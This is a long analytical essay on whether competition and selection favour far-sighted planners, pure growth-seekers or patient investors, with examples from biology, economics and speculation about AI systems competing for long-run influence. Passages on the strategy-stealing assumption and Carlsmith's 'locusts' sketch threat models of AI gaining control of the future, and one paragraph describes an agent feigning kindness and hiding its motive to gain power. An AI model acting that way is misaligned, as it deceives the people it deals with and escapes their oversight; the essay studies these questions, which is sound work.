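Judging when to invest takes time and energy that a rival can put into growth. If this lowers the five planners' growth by 1% in each generation, and they never find a use for their judgement, their expected number falls from five to one in about 160 generations. A rare chance to use it could make up for the loss. If a crisis came every 50 generations, the planners would keep pace with their rivals if they were about 1.65 times as likely to survive it. If crises were rarer or planning helped less, selection would slowly remove the planners even though every decision they made was correct.

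Dawkins describes how selection trims abilities that use more resources than their benefits justify. Henry Ford is said to have sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They found that the kingpins always had years of life left, so Ford ordered cheaper ones. Selection would similarly thin a gibbon's thigh bone if it never broke, because gibbons that put the material to better use would leave more offspring. Dawkins takes the story from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who used it to discuss the evolution of intelligence. By the same reasoning, selection would trim an ability to plan 50 years ahead in an animal that lives for five years and whose offspring gain nothing from the plan.

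Long chains of reasoning are rare in animals, which fits the view that selection favours short-term survival. *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, describing a 1970 experiment in which chimpanzees learned to choose between two keys. One key started a sequence of five boxes leading to food, and the other started a sequence leading nowhere. Yudkowsky knew of no species outside the primates that could do the same. He wrote that learning to repeat whatever has brought a reward seems to evolve much more easily. This evidence fits two explanations. Planning may use too many resources for most animals, or it may just be hard for evolution to build, in which case engineers might build it cheaply.

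Machines would still need far more computation to plan further ahead. An agent with three options at every step has 59,049 possible sequences to compare over ten steps and about 3.5 billion over twenty. If it compares all of them, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets it look only about six steps further ahead. Good planners avoid most of this work by ignoring hopeless options and grouping similar ones, but their rules about what to ignore can be wrong.

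### When looking further ahead does harm

Firms have strong reasons to think about their rivals when they plan. *Reasoning about competitive reactions* presents three exploratory studies of whether managers try to predict how competitors will respond to their moves. The managers thought about competitors' past and future behaviour but seldom tried to predict reactions. Competitive intelligence experts and other experienced managers attributed this more to the low returns people expect from such predictions than to the cost of making them. In the earlier formula for the spread of far-sighted agents, this corresponds to a low perceived benefit of foresight, b, more than to a high perceived cost of planning, c.

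The doubt is reasonable if rivals respond as Simandan (2021) describes in *Iterative lagged asymmetric responses in strategic management and long-range planning*. A firm that makes a move should expect a series of countermoves that are very different in kind from its own and start at an unknown time. For instance, a firm that cuts its prices may face a lawsuit two years later and a rival's new product the year after. To forecast all of this, the firm would have to get both the type and the timing right several times in a row.

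Whether a poor forecast is better than none can be worked out in a simple model. An agent gets 100 chances to invest for the distant future. Ten of the investments would succeed and add 5 units each to its later growth, while the other 90 would fail and lose 1 unit each. The agent's forecasts are right with probability q for both kinds, and it invests whenever the forecast is favourable. On average it gains

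50q − 90(1 − q) = 140q − 90

A short-sighted rival that never makes such investments neither gains nor loses. The forecaster is 22 units ahead of this rival at 80% accuracy, breaks even at about 64%, and is 6 units behind at 60%. Forecasts can thus be clearly better than a coin toss and still do harm, because most of the investments are bad and even a fairly accurate forecaster makes many of the bad ones.

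Accuracy usually falls with distance. Suppose a forecast is built up in steps, and each step has a 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. After n steps its accuracy is

q = 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.9^n

This is about 80% after five steps, 66% after eleven and 64% after twelve, just below the break-even point. An agent that acts on forecasts twelve or more steps ahead will therefore do worse than one that ignores them. If the chance of error at each step were 1%, forecasts would remain useful for about 62 steps. The useful horizon in this model depends on forecast quality and the stakes, not on how much the agent cares about the future.

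If each successful investment added more than 9 units, even investing at random would beat never investing, so the short-sighted rule would lose however poor the forecasts were.

Greenblatt's reply partly holds up under this test. A planner that knows how accurate its forecasts are will stop acting on them after eleven steps, and from then on will do no worse than its rival, apart from the resources it used to make them. But it will also behave just like an agent that doesn't care what happens beyond that point. Its distant aims will give it an advantage only if its forecasts improve or the stakes rise.

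However, an agent with distant aims may not need to forecast all the way to them. *Against long term thinking* draws on the board game kalah, where a player can look too few moves ahead, but also too many if the middle of the game decides who has control. The essay predicts that strong AI will arrive within the next 10 to 100 years and almost entirely determine who controls what comes after. If so, someone who cares about the next million years should plan mainly for those decades, which are much easier to forecast. But it is difficult to know in advance which moment will be decisive.

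### Rules of thumb against reasoning

A rule of thumb can beat even sound deliberation, because other agents react to how someone decides. A contributor to the online debates about AI and kindness suggested that people with more mental computing power would lie more and calculate their own advantage more often. Since such calculation takes mental effort and others can notice when someone is doing it, caring about one's friends competes well with it. The critic had similarly said that most people are kind because they like being kind, not because they have worked out that it benefits them.

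The same contributor expected this to be less common among AI systems, which can have much larger "brains", but thought that some problems would always take too much computation to solve properly. A sufficiently capable agent might think the right amount in each situation and use rules of thumb wherever they work best. That would restore Greenblatt's argument, since the planner could copy its rivals' rules as well as their actions. But copying is harder where the advantage comes from the motive. If people trust a friend because the friend isn't calculating, an agent that is kind only to gain power must hide its motive, and will lose their trust if it fails to.

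Rules of thumb can also fail when conditions change, as Dawkins illustrates with moths. Many insects steer by flying at a fixed angle to the light of the moon or stars. That light comes from so far away that its rays are practically parallel, so the rule keeps the insect on a straight course with almost no thought. A candle's rays spread out from a nearby point, so the same rule sends a moth spiralling into the flame. A moth that could reason about light would survive the candle, but for most of the history of moths there were no candles, and the reasoning would have used energy every night.

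The reader who questioned Christiano about far-sighted systems with stable values was thinking of competitors that might be efficient without being consistent planners. The reader wrote that many AI researchers seem to prefer a "heuristic soup", meaning a design with many rules of thumb and no single overall aim. The reader worried that the planners humans can build in the time available might be able to survive only if they have no competitors.

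Christiano answers that rivals unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, but this doesn't help planners that have already died out. Early planners would have to devote the full resources that planning requires while their forecasts were still poor, and they might need even more to make sure that their successors kept the same aims. Christiano put the probability that people would deal with the problems of the transition to machine intelligence above 50%, but not at 90%. His reason was that everyone wants the same outcome and no one can yet see the obstacles clearly enough to be confident that they are too hard. This is a reason to expect people to protect planning systems while they are weak, but not to expect those systems to win an open competition.

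The participant who had doubted that kindness would last proposed a way to reconcile the two views. An agent can compete either because its values happen to lead it to do what succeeds or because it reasons well enough to do what succeeds whatever its values are. The participant tentatively expected the earliest AI systems to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as humans, so that selection would at first act mostly on their values, and only later on their patience and strategic skill. If so, agents with distant aims are most at risk at the start, when they are few and plan badly. To survive this period, they would need either aims that happened to suit the early competition or help from someone outside it.

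## The case that selection favours growth for its own sake

A third view is that selection favours agents that pursue growth for its own sake. These agents expand and leave as many successors as they can, without caring what those successors want. This distinguishes them from agents that plan for a distant goal and from agents that only try to last until the next round. If early competition favours agents whose aims happen to suit it, growth should do well as an aim at every stage.

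An agent can grow for its own sake in two senses. It may want growth as an end in itself, or it may just tend to spread, as a weed does, without wanting anything. The replicator equation is the same for both, because it contains only growth rates. Neither kind of agent necessarily ends up with long-run power, because that requires successors that share the founder's aims.

In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Nick Bostrom imagined where such growth might lead if minds ran on computers and competed freely. Some minds, which he called eudaemonic, spend part of their resources on friendship, art and play, while others spend everything on multiplying. If play doesn't return the resources it uses, the second kind spreads, and the result could be a complex and productive society that has lost everything people care about. Bostrom noted that much human play and display may have evolved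 because it advertises qualities that are hard to fake. He doubted that play would survive for this reason once minds could check one another's abilities more directly.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's Eudaimonians avoid this fate by expanding first and living well later. Whether people could do the same against AI systems depends on the assumption Christiano (2019) describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with different aims from people's could use to influence the distant future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. The imitation argument makes the same claim about any agent with long-run aims.

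The name comes from a mathematical proof about games in which an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, but the proof doesn't show how the first player should play.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor applied similar reasoning to influence over the future. If people start with 99% of the world's resources and an AI system has 1%, the people can divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the system. If every group competes as well as the system does, by symmetry the people should end up with 99% of the influence. The argument holds only if one side's gain is always another's loss. But a competitor can threaten to destroy things that everyone values, and a small group can leave larger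 groups to reduce dangers that all of them share.

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption might fail, several of which favour growth in particular. Machines and institutions are easier to build for a goal when anyone can check whether they are achieving it, and many people can coordinate more easily around a simple goal. A firm's quarterly accounts show its sales but not whether its customers' lives have improved. People also want things during the competition that are unrelated to influence, such as staying alive and sane.

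In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, objected that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that they wouldn't need to understand it, because they could ask their own AI system to acquire influence for them to use later, and that system could identify valuable resources as well as its rivals could. This answers the objection if people can build such a system and choose to use it. Christiano worried that many would instead give their resources to some other AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That system's aims would then gain an advantage, even if somebody had worked out how to build an AI system that served people faithfully.

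### A rival that only wants to expand

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two ways competition can destroy what people value. In the first, all the competitors lose. For example, two countries in an arms race might both be better off if they agreed to keep smaller arsenals, though an agreement may be hard to reach. In the second, competition puts certain aims at a disadvantage, and the side that benefits has no reason to agree to limit it.

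Carlsmith's main example of the second problem is a value system whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Like Shulman, he compares it to locusts. He contrasts it with a stock example in writing on AI, a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. That machine needs matter for its paper clips, so it would rather not waste a galaxy on a small gain in speed, whereas the locusts would burn the galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A civilisation that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else would have to burn it too or fall behind. Over the ten billion light years of Shulman's example, being 1% slower would leave it 100 million light years behind.

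Suppose two civilisations have 100 star systems each, and each burns 50 to keep pace with the other. If one of them makes paper clips, both gain by agreeing to burn none, since neither gets ahead and each has twice as much left to use for its own purposes. Locusts would gain nothing from this agreement, because they have no use for the 50 systems except as fuel. Carlsmith adds that it makes no sense to hold back unilaterally against locusts in the hope that they will do the same.

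Some bargains might still be possible. If a war would slow the locusts down, they would have a reason to accept a truce, or to leave a region alone in return for fuel. Carlsmith's locusts are harder to bargain with partly because he stipulates that they also love building weapons.

He admits that choosing the rival himself made his task easier. Some possible value system almost certainly has an advantage over ours, but real competition may never produce it. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. But he thinks competition could gradually push agents towards growth. An agent that once wanted territory as a means may come to want it for its own sake, and then it never stops expanding to use what it has gained. If each small step helps it compete, selection can favour growth even if no full-blown locust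 existed at the start.

Carlsmith mentions several other disadvantages, which could help a rival even if it had no special love of growth:

- An agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The winning strategy may cause suffering or tyranny, which the agent wants to prevent.
- The agent may have to protect vulnerable dependants, such as biological humans.
- Its values may be harder to persuade others of.
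- It may stop to consider whether it is making a mistake, while a rival goes ahead with something that it would reject if it thought about it.
- It may spend resources on preventing value drift, while a rival doesn't care what its successors value.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* illustrates how a strong wish for one's own survival could be a handicap even in the short term. It discusses computer emulations of human brains, which an employer could copy and delete freely if they did not object. People's productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so the employer could save each emulation regularly, find the moment when it worked best, and start a new copy from that moment for each short task. If average productivity were half the peak, the fresh copies would do twice as much work. But this works smoothly only with emulations that don't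 mind being deleted.

How much locusts could win also depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence is easier. If distance helps defenders, as Shulman thought, whoever reaches resources first may be able to protect them with a small fraction of their value. But the most efficient structures in space may be too big to dodge an attack. If defence is easier, locusts can take whatever nobody has claimed, but slower civilisations keep what they reach first.

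### The fastest colonists

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what a race through space would select for. Colonists land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards further oases. The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies have varied values and make their own decisions. Hanson argues that, after long enough, the colonists at the leading edge will be those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

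The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

Here R(s) is the amount of resources the colony has for seeds after staying at its oasis for a time s, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. As long as G is at least 1, selection at the edge favours the highest average speed, which is the distance between stops divided by the combined time of one stay and one flight.

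For example, suppose a colony can launch one seed when it lands, and that number doubles each year it stays. Flights take 40 years, and one seed in 256 survives. A colony that stays for ten years can launch 1,024 seeds, of which four survive on average. A colony that leaves after eight years launches only 256, of which one survives on average, but it saves two years at every stop. After 25 stops its line is 50 years ahead, more than the 48 years it needs for another stay and flight. By then none of the slower line's members are at the edge, though it may have far more members overall.

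Hanson finds that the winners would have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the expanding wave, so they would wait any length of time for a sufficient gain at the place the wave had reached by then. Otherwise they would pay little attention to what they left behind. Stragglers would hurry to catch up instead of starting slow projects, and the model allows for large regions that look empty but still contain vast unused resources. The colonists would keep reaching new places but control little of what happened in the old ones, so they would have less long-run power than their range suggests.

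Hanson also quotes astronomers who expected selection to have the opposite effect. Michael Papagiannis thought the limits of a finite system would eliminate civilisations that could not give up material growth. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought aggressive civilisations would not last long after developing apocalyptic weapons. Hanson regards such theories as intuitive and wanted to replace them with formal economics. But his model doesn't include a weapon that could end the whole expansion. If one existed, the type that grew fastest over a thousand years might be extinct within a million.

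The colonists' behaviour also depends on their independence. Hanson (2008) contrasts descendants who would plunder their environment as fast as possible with others who would seek to develop it sustainably. He argues that the mix of the two will depend on how strongly the descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

### The cost of loyal successors

Growers may have an advantage even where speed of travel doesn't matter. In an internet forum essay on whether competition will keep shaping values, the author objects that the imitation argument assumes agents can ensure their successors share their values without putting themselves at a disadvantage. In practice, an agent may have to test each new design, limit how freely it copies itself, and reject improvements whose effects on its aims it can't predict. An agent that is content with any successor needs none of these precautions.

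People already make similar sacrifices. Some give money to charity while they are young because they fear losing the desire to give, although they might have more to give if they invested the money first. Some deeply religious people avoid learning things that might disturb their faith.

The author calls agents autopoietic, or "self-making", if their actions increase, in expectation, the number and influence of similar beings in the future. The definition is only about behaviour, so a machine that wants paper clips could meet it, and so could an agent following fixed rules that happen to have this effect. The author says that the most effectively autopoietic agents will control the future basically by definition. That makes the term useful as a label, but the definition doesn't specify how similar the successors must be.

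According to the essay, agents that create beings more like themselves will have more descendants like themselves, which favours similarity. But ensuring similarity slows growth, which favours agents that put less effort into it. The author therefore expects selection to favour an intermediate level of value stability that varies with circumstances.

An agent can do best by checking its successors enough to reduce drift but not eliminate it. Suppose that 8% of its successors lose its aims in each generation if it does nothing, and that every 1% of growth it uses to check them halves this figure. Its total loss, from drift and checks together, is 8% without checks, 5% if it uses 1% of growth on them, 4% if it uses 2% or 3%, and 4.5% if it uses 4%. The agent therefore does best to accept that between 1% and 2% of its successors will lose its aims. A rival that accepts any successor loses nothing,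 so it grows faster by about 0.04 per generation and could rise from 1% of the population to half in about 115 generations.

However, even growth for its own sake can spread only if successors inherit the tendency to expand. If they could want anything at all, some would not want to expand and would fall behind. This tendency is probably easier to pass on reliably than a shared final aim, because a parent can observe whether its successors are expanding more easily than it can find out what they ultimately want.

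The essay's historical evidence is weaker than its theoretical argument. Many countries founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those colonies became very influential. The author counts this as influence for the parent countries too. But these examples leave out colonies that failed, and a country has little power over a former colony that turns against it. The author also observes that the most powerful societies today are not those that try hardest to keep themselves unchanged. This is some evidence that selection does not favour maximum stability, though the societies being compared differ in many other ways.

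The author speculates that selection tolerates the most value drift near new frontiers, such as an untouched solar system or a new kind of computer processor. Agents can gain by expanding recklessly into unclaimed resources, and successors with an unfamiliar design are hard to predict. Where the supply of resources is fixed, the average agent can only replace itself, so it gains less from haste.

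### How a small group takes over

Crawford's model illustrates how fast a small group of growers could take over. His fanatics have distant aims, but the replicator equation would give the same curves for a group that only wanted to grow. In the run described earlier, where the fanatics start at 0.2% of the population and the patient altruists at 1%, the fanatics overtake the altruists after about 5.4 steps, when each group has about 11%. The altruists' share keeps rising for another three steps, so someone watching only that share would wrongly think they were winning. By the end of that rise the fanatics have half the population, and by step 15 they have about 94% and the altruists about 5%.

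One of Crawford's figures is wrong. He writes that a group with a 10% advantage grows from 1% to 5% of the population in seven steps. His equation gives only about 2% by then, and reaching 5% takes about 17 steps, as in the earlier example with the same advantage.

Crawford gives reasons why either fanatical movements or altruists might grow faster. Fanatical movements often spread quickly in times of crisis because they offer simple answers and a strong group identity. They are also more ready to seize power ruthlessly, while people who care about the future may hesitate to act. But altruists may be better at judging what will work and more willing to compromise and cooperate.

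An example in Crawford's appendix shows that agents that grow fastest only in bursts can lose to a steadier rival. Altruists start at 5% of the population and always grow at a rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each and take turns growing at a rate of 2, while the other nine grow at 0.8. Some fanatical group is therefore always growing faster than the altruists. But over ten steps, each fanatical group gets only one turn and averages a rate of 0.92, so under the equation the altruists end up with about 95% of the population. The third view therefore depends on growers that can sustain their pace.

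### Error correction and postponement

Defenders of the imitation argument mainly reply that digital copying can correct errors and that agents can postpone spending on their final aims. Error correction addresses value drift caused by faulty copying, but not drift caused by deliberate improvements. The forum essay considers machines that keep their aims in a separate component and change everything else. Its author doubts that powerful AI systems will be so neatly organised, and argues that a machine might stop pursuing its aims even if it preserved the component labelled as containing them.

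However, copying can reduce this problem. If an agent spends 1,000 units of resources on testing a new design and then makes a million copies, the testing uses a thousandth of a unit per copy. Not caring about successors' aims is therefore a large advantage only while designs keep changing and agents make few copies of each. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped changing, so his colonists could copy a tested design indefinitely and would gain little by neglecting its aims.

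Postponing play resolves Bostrom's worry about it, if the minds that value play are willing to wait. Postponement works for any aim that an agent can fulfil just as well later. It doesn't help an agent that refuses to lie, since lying now and being honest later would still break its rule. It also doesn't help vulnerable dependants, who have to live through the competition. In a competition with locusts, postponement works only if colonists can keep up without burning most of the resources they hope to use later. Shulman thought they could, but Carlsmith thinks that depends on physics that nobody yet knows well enough.

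Under a related proposal, cautious people could let AI systems compete for resources on their behalf while they take their time deciding what they want. Hesitating would then put them at much less of a disadvantage, if the systems were loyal and could protect people from the competition. But people would still have to decide quickly whether to launch such systems, and a less cautious rival might launch first.

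Even with error correction and postponement, a far-sighted agent can't be as indifferent as its rival to what its successors want. It can reduce the resources needed to check their aims and accept a little drift, but if it stopped caring about those aims altogether, it would give up the long-run power it was competing for.

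## Whether patient agents end up with the resources: results from economics

The idea that patient investors accumulate much of the wealth, which Christiano mentions, is an old one in economics, and economists have proved versions of it. They measure patience with a discount factor, which is the weight a person gives to a benefit one year away compared with the same benefit now. Someone with a discount factor of 0.97 values next year's bread at 97% of today's, and bread two years away at 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%. A more patient person has a discount factor closer to 1.

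### Ramsey's two classes

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, conjectured that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy in which no household may borrow. Such an economy has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

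The reason is that the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, because each extra machine adds less to output. Suppose the most patient household will keep its savings for a return of 3% a year, while all the others want at least 4%. If the return is 3.5%, the others run down their savings and the patient household adds to its own. The economy can settle only at a return of 3%, where the patient household keeps its savings constant and the others want to hold none.

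The impatient households lose their capital but keep their wages. If wages make up two-thirds of output and 100 households supply equal amounts of labour, the 99 impatient ones still receive 66% of output. They keep this income because they cannot borrow against it. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) compares Becker's result with Truman Bewley's 1982 result for an economy that allows borrowing. There, impatient households can borrow against future wages to consume more today, and after a finite time they consume nothing. This is much closer to elimination, but it assumes that people keep paying their debts even when that leaves them nothing to consume.

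Whether the economy settles into a resting state can depend on how the model treats time. Mitra and Sorger prove that when time runs continuously, the most patient household owns all the capital from some date onwards, wherever the economy starts. When time moves in steps, as in Becker's own model, economists have found cases in which capital moves in cycles or chaotically, and one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. The general result for models with time steps is only that every less patient household's capital keeps returning to zero.

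### Which traders survive

Becker's households face no uncertainty, but investors have to bet on events. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that if everyone in a market saves at the same rate, all the wealth eventually goes to traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth in the next period.

A bet on a biased coin shows why the logarithm matters. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads at even odds. If she stakes half of her wealth on every toss, her expected wealth rises by 10% per toss. But one win and one loss together turn 100 into 75, and over a long series of tosses her wealth almost certainly shrinks, by about 3% per toss. If she stakes a fifth of her wealth instead, her expected wealth rises by only 4% per toss, though her wealth grows in the long run by about 2% per toss. Staking a fifth maximises the expected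 logarithm of her wealth and so gives the highest long-run growth.

When saving rules are fixed, who ends up richest depends partly on attitudes to risk, and it can be traders with inaccurate beliefs if nobody follows the logarithmic rule. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and showed that, among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately drive the others out of the market.

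Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, put patience and accuracy together. They assume that traders have made every exchange that would benefit both sides. This happens in a competitive economy with complete markets, meaning markets where people can buy a claim on any future event, such as a payment due only if it rains in Leeds on a given day. In such an economy, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, state the result for a simple case as a survival index:

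survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error

The belief error is zero for a trader whose probabilities are correct, and it grows as those probabilities move away from the truth. (Formally, it is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of each event's true probability to its believed probability, weighted by the true probabilities.) Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

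Patience can therefore make up for only small errors in beliefs. Suppose traders bet once a year on a fair coin. An impatient trader with a discount factor of 0.96 and correct beliefs has an index of about −0.041. A patient trader with a discount factor of 0.97 who thinks heads comes up 60% of the time has a lower index, about −0.051, and so vanishes. The patient trader wins only if they believe the probability of heads is between about 43% and 57%. Far-sighted agents that forecast badly can also lose in a market, even when saving carries no penalty.

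The index leaves out tastes for risk because they affect how fast the impatient trader's consumption falls, but not where it ends. Once two traders have made every worthwhile exchange, the value of an extra loaf to one, divided by its value to the other, changes each year by the ratio of their discount factors, adjusted for their beliefs. If this relative value keeps moving in the same direction, an extra loaf must eventually be worth vastly more to the impatient trader than to the patient one. When the total supply is limited, that can happen only if the impatient trader has almost nothing to eat.

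### How slowly patience wins

The speed is easiest to calculate for two traders with equal beliefs and logarithmic utility, which means that each 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are. Each year, the ratio of their consumption changes by the ratio of their discount factors. With factors of 0.97 and 0.96, the patient trader gains on the other by about 1.04% a year. If the patient trader starts with 1% of total consumption, the share is about 2.8% after a century. To reach half, the odds must rise 99-fold, which takes

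ln 99 / ln(0.97/0.96) ≈ 443 years

The same calculation applies to wealth. If both traders dislike risk more, so that the value of an extra loaf is inversely proportional to the square of consumption rather than to consumption itself, the wait doubles to nearly 890 years. A difference of one percentage point in patience is therefore a weak selective force compared with wars and changes of dynasty, several of which usually occur within four centuries.

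A trader can win while caring very little about the distant future. At a discount factor of 0.97, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 5% of the same benefit today, and one 1,000 years away for about six parts in a hundred trillion. This trader takes over because the only rival is even less patient. The traders in these models hold wealth so that they can consume later, not because they want power for its own sake.

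Robin Hanson went further in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences* (2003), taking Blume and Easley's work to suggest that if selection shapes our descendants, they will not discount future consumption at all and will revise their beliefs as probability theory requires. This follows only if ever more patient types keep appearing, because selection can favour only the most patient trader already in the market. These types must also pass on their patience, but the theorem does not model descendants. Hanson had already pointed out in *Evolved Preferences* (1997) that sexual reproduction favours much less patience than investment does.

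### Where the result fails

Few real markets are complete. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how a well-informed trader can lose when some claims can't be traded. Suppose the only available investment is a farm, and optimists have bid up its price until the well-informed trader expects almost no return. In a complete market, that trader could profit from the optimists' mistake by betting against them on particular harvests. Without such bets, the trader can only buy the overpriced farm or consume more now. Consuming more may be the right decision, but the optimists keep saving and eventually own nearly everything.

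Tastes matter again in this case. A well-informed trader with logarithmic utility saves the same fraction of wealth whatever the expected return, and so does not stop saving when prices are high. Blume and Easley credit Sandroni with the observation that markets favour such traders even when claims are missing. Blume and Easley's counterexamples prove that accurate traders can lose, but do not show how often this happens.

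A society might also limit trading on purpose. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge whether people with conflicting beliefs are better off under restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs. A government that protects impatient or mistaken people from ruin in this way would also keep them in the population.

The theorem about vanishing traders also assumes that total resources stay below some fixed limit. The result still holds if they grow slowly enough, but it may fail if they grow too fast. For example, suppose traders have logarithmic utility and the economy grows by 2% a year. An impatient trader whose share falls by 1% a year still gets richer and consumes about 1% more every year, even as that share approaches zero. This trader is in the same position as the agent in an earlier section that keeps a small, secure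 holding while others take all the new resources.

Taxes can change the outcome even when markets are complete. Taxing everybody's wealth at the same rate doesn't affect the ratio of wealth between two traders with logarithmic utility. But if a government taxes only the patient trader, at 1% a year, the 443 years become about 14,700, and at 1.04% the patient trader stops gaining on the other. A tax on large fortunes only would at first speed up the patient trader's gains, because it would fall on the impatient trader, who starts with 99% of the wealth. Once only the patient trader's fortune was large enough to tax, a high enough rate would stop those gains and leave the impatient trader with a lasting share.

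Blume and Easley's models also assume that traders live for ever, whereas real owners die and leave their wealth to heirs, who may be less patient. Suppose patient owners have a discount factor of 0.97 and each hold their wealth for 30 years, long enough for it to grow by about 36% relative to that of impatient rivals. If more than about 27% of their wealth then goes to impatient heirs, the share in patient hands falls from one generation to the next. Patient owners as a group can therefore keep their share of wealth despite a lot of value drift of this kind, in which children spend their parents' savings. But this threshold falls as the difference in patience shrinks. With discount factors of 0.97 and 0.969, it would be only about 3%.

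In some models of mortal traders, selection cannot operate. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, discuss a well-known model of noise traders, people who trade on worthless signals. A new generation of traders replaces each old one, and the proportion of noise traders is fixed in advance. Noise traders can earn higher expected returns than sensible traders because they take more risk, but their returns don't affect how many noise traders are in the next generation. In Lewontin's terms, the model has variation and differential success but no heritability. Blume and Easley also warn against taking the comparison with biology too far, since markets move wealth between people and contain nothing that corresponds to genes.

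### Firms that maximise profit and fail

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) show in a model that a firm that maximises profit is almost certain to fail, and that its expected lifetime is finite. Each firm has a stock of capital and uncertain earnings, and it fails when the capital runs out. Profit means the total the firm can expect to pay its owners, with later payments discounted. The result is nearly the opposite of a common argument in economics, which holds that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximised profit, because the others go bankrupt.

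Such a firm keeps a reserve, because bankruptcy would end its payments to its owners. But each addition to the reserve makes the firm only slightly safer and delays a payment that the owners would rather have now. Above some level, the delay outweighs the added safety, so the firm pays out everything beyond that level. Its capital therefore never exceeds an amount that a long enough run of losses can wipe out, and given unlimited time, such a run will happen.

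Their model gives exact numbers when the firm cannot choose its risks. Suppose a firm earns 10 units a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and its owners discount the future at 5% a year. The best ceiling is about 36 units, and a firm that starts there lasts about 620 years on average. A cautious firm with the same earnings and the same 36 units might pay its owners a steady 6 units a year and keep the rest. Its chance of never failing is

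1 − e^(−2 × (10 − 6) × 36 / 100) ≈ 94%

Yet the owners are better off with the firm that will fail. It is worth 200 units to them, while 6 units a year would be worth only 120, even if paid forever. The cautious firm survives by building up reserves that never benefit its owners.

Maximising value and maximising survival are therefore different aims, even for an agent that reasons perfectly and knows that bankruptcy is final. A profit-maximising firm that can choose its risks treats survival as a means to profit and protects it most when bankruptcy is near. It makes the same choices as a firm that cares only about surviving when its capital is almost gone. As its capital approaches the ceiling, it chooses the highest average earnings, even if they are riskier. Greenblatt was right that a far-sighted agent will protect its own survival, but how much it does so depends on what else it wants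 and how heavily it discounts the future.

More patience lengthens the firm's life. If the owners discount at 20% a year, the ceiling drops to about 21 units and the firm lasts 30 years on average. At 1%, the ceiling is about 53 units and the average lifetime is some 18,000 years. Dutta and Radner's result therefore doesn't support short-sightedness, although any fixed discount rate, however low, leads to eventual failure in their model. A manager in the model who wanted to control the firm in the distant future would keep more in reserve than its owners would like.

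Cautious firms still have to find investors. Dutta and Radner assume that firms differ in productivity, so an unusually productive firm can pay investors the going rate and its manager can keep the rest in the business as a reserve. Competition for funds then doesn't remove cautious firms that are productive enough to do both. The traditional argument would hold if every investor could choose among unlimited copies of the most productive firm, because only profit-maximisers would then attract money.

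Firms that never fail accumulate over time. Suppose that each year nine profit-maximising firms open, with an average life of 30 years, and one firm opens that will never fail. The number of profit-maximisers levels off at about 270, while the number of permanent firms rises by one a year. The two kinds are equally common after 270 years, and after 2,700 years the permanent firms outnumber the others ten to one. If the profit-maximisers lasted 620 years on average, the two kinds would take about 5,600 years to become equally common.

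Takeovers could also interfere over so long a period. A firm with a large idle reserve is an attractive target, and Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a takeover could limit how much managers hoard. Selection can also work against profit-maximising firms while favouring the owners who demand that they maximise profits. An owner who receives generous dividends for 30 years can invest them in other businesses, and may be richer when the firm collapses than the owner of a more cautious firm.

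### Wealth that others can take

In all these models, property rights are secure. Mitra and Sorger's households can lose capital by spending it or through wear and tear, but nobody can take it from them. Blume and Easley's traders honour every claim they have sold, however poor that leaves them. The theorems support the claim that if somebody enforces property rights and the other assumptions hold, wealth moves towards patient owners with accurate beliefs. This is good evidence about Christiano's investors, but much weaker evidence about who would hold power if competitors could take one another's resources by force.

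Small losses by force are enough to cancel a small advantage in patience. In the example with discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96, a raid that took half of the patient trader's wealth once every 67 years would wipe out the gain from saving. If the impatient trader kept what was taken, even rarer raids would be enough. The patient trader could hire guards, but spending more than about 1% of their wealth on guards each year would also use up the advantage.

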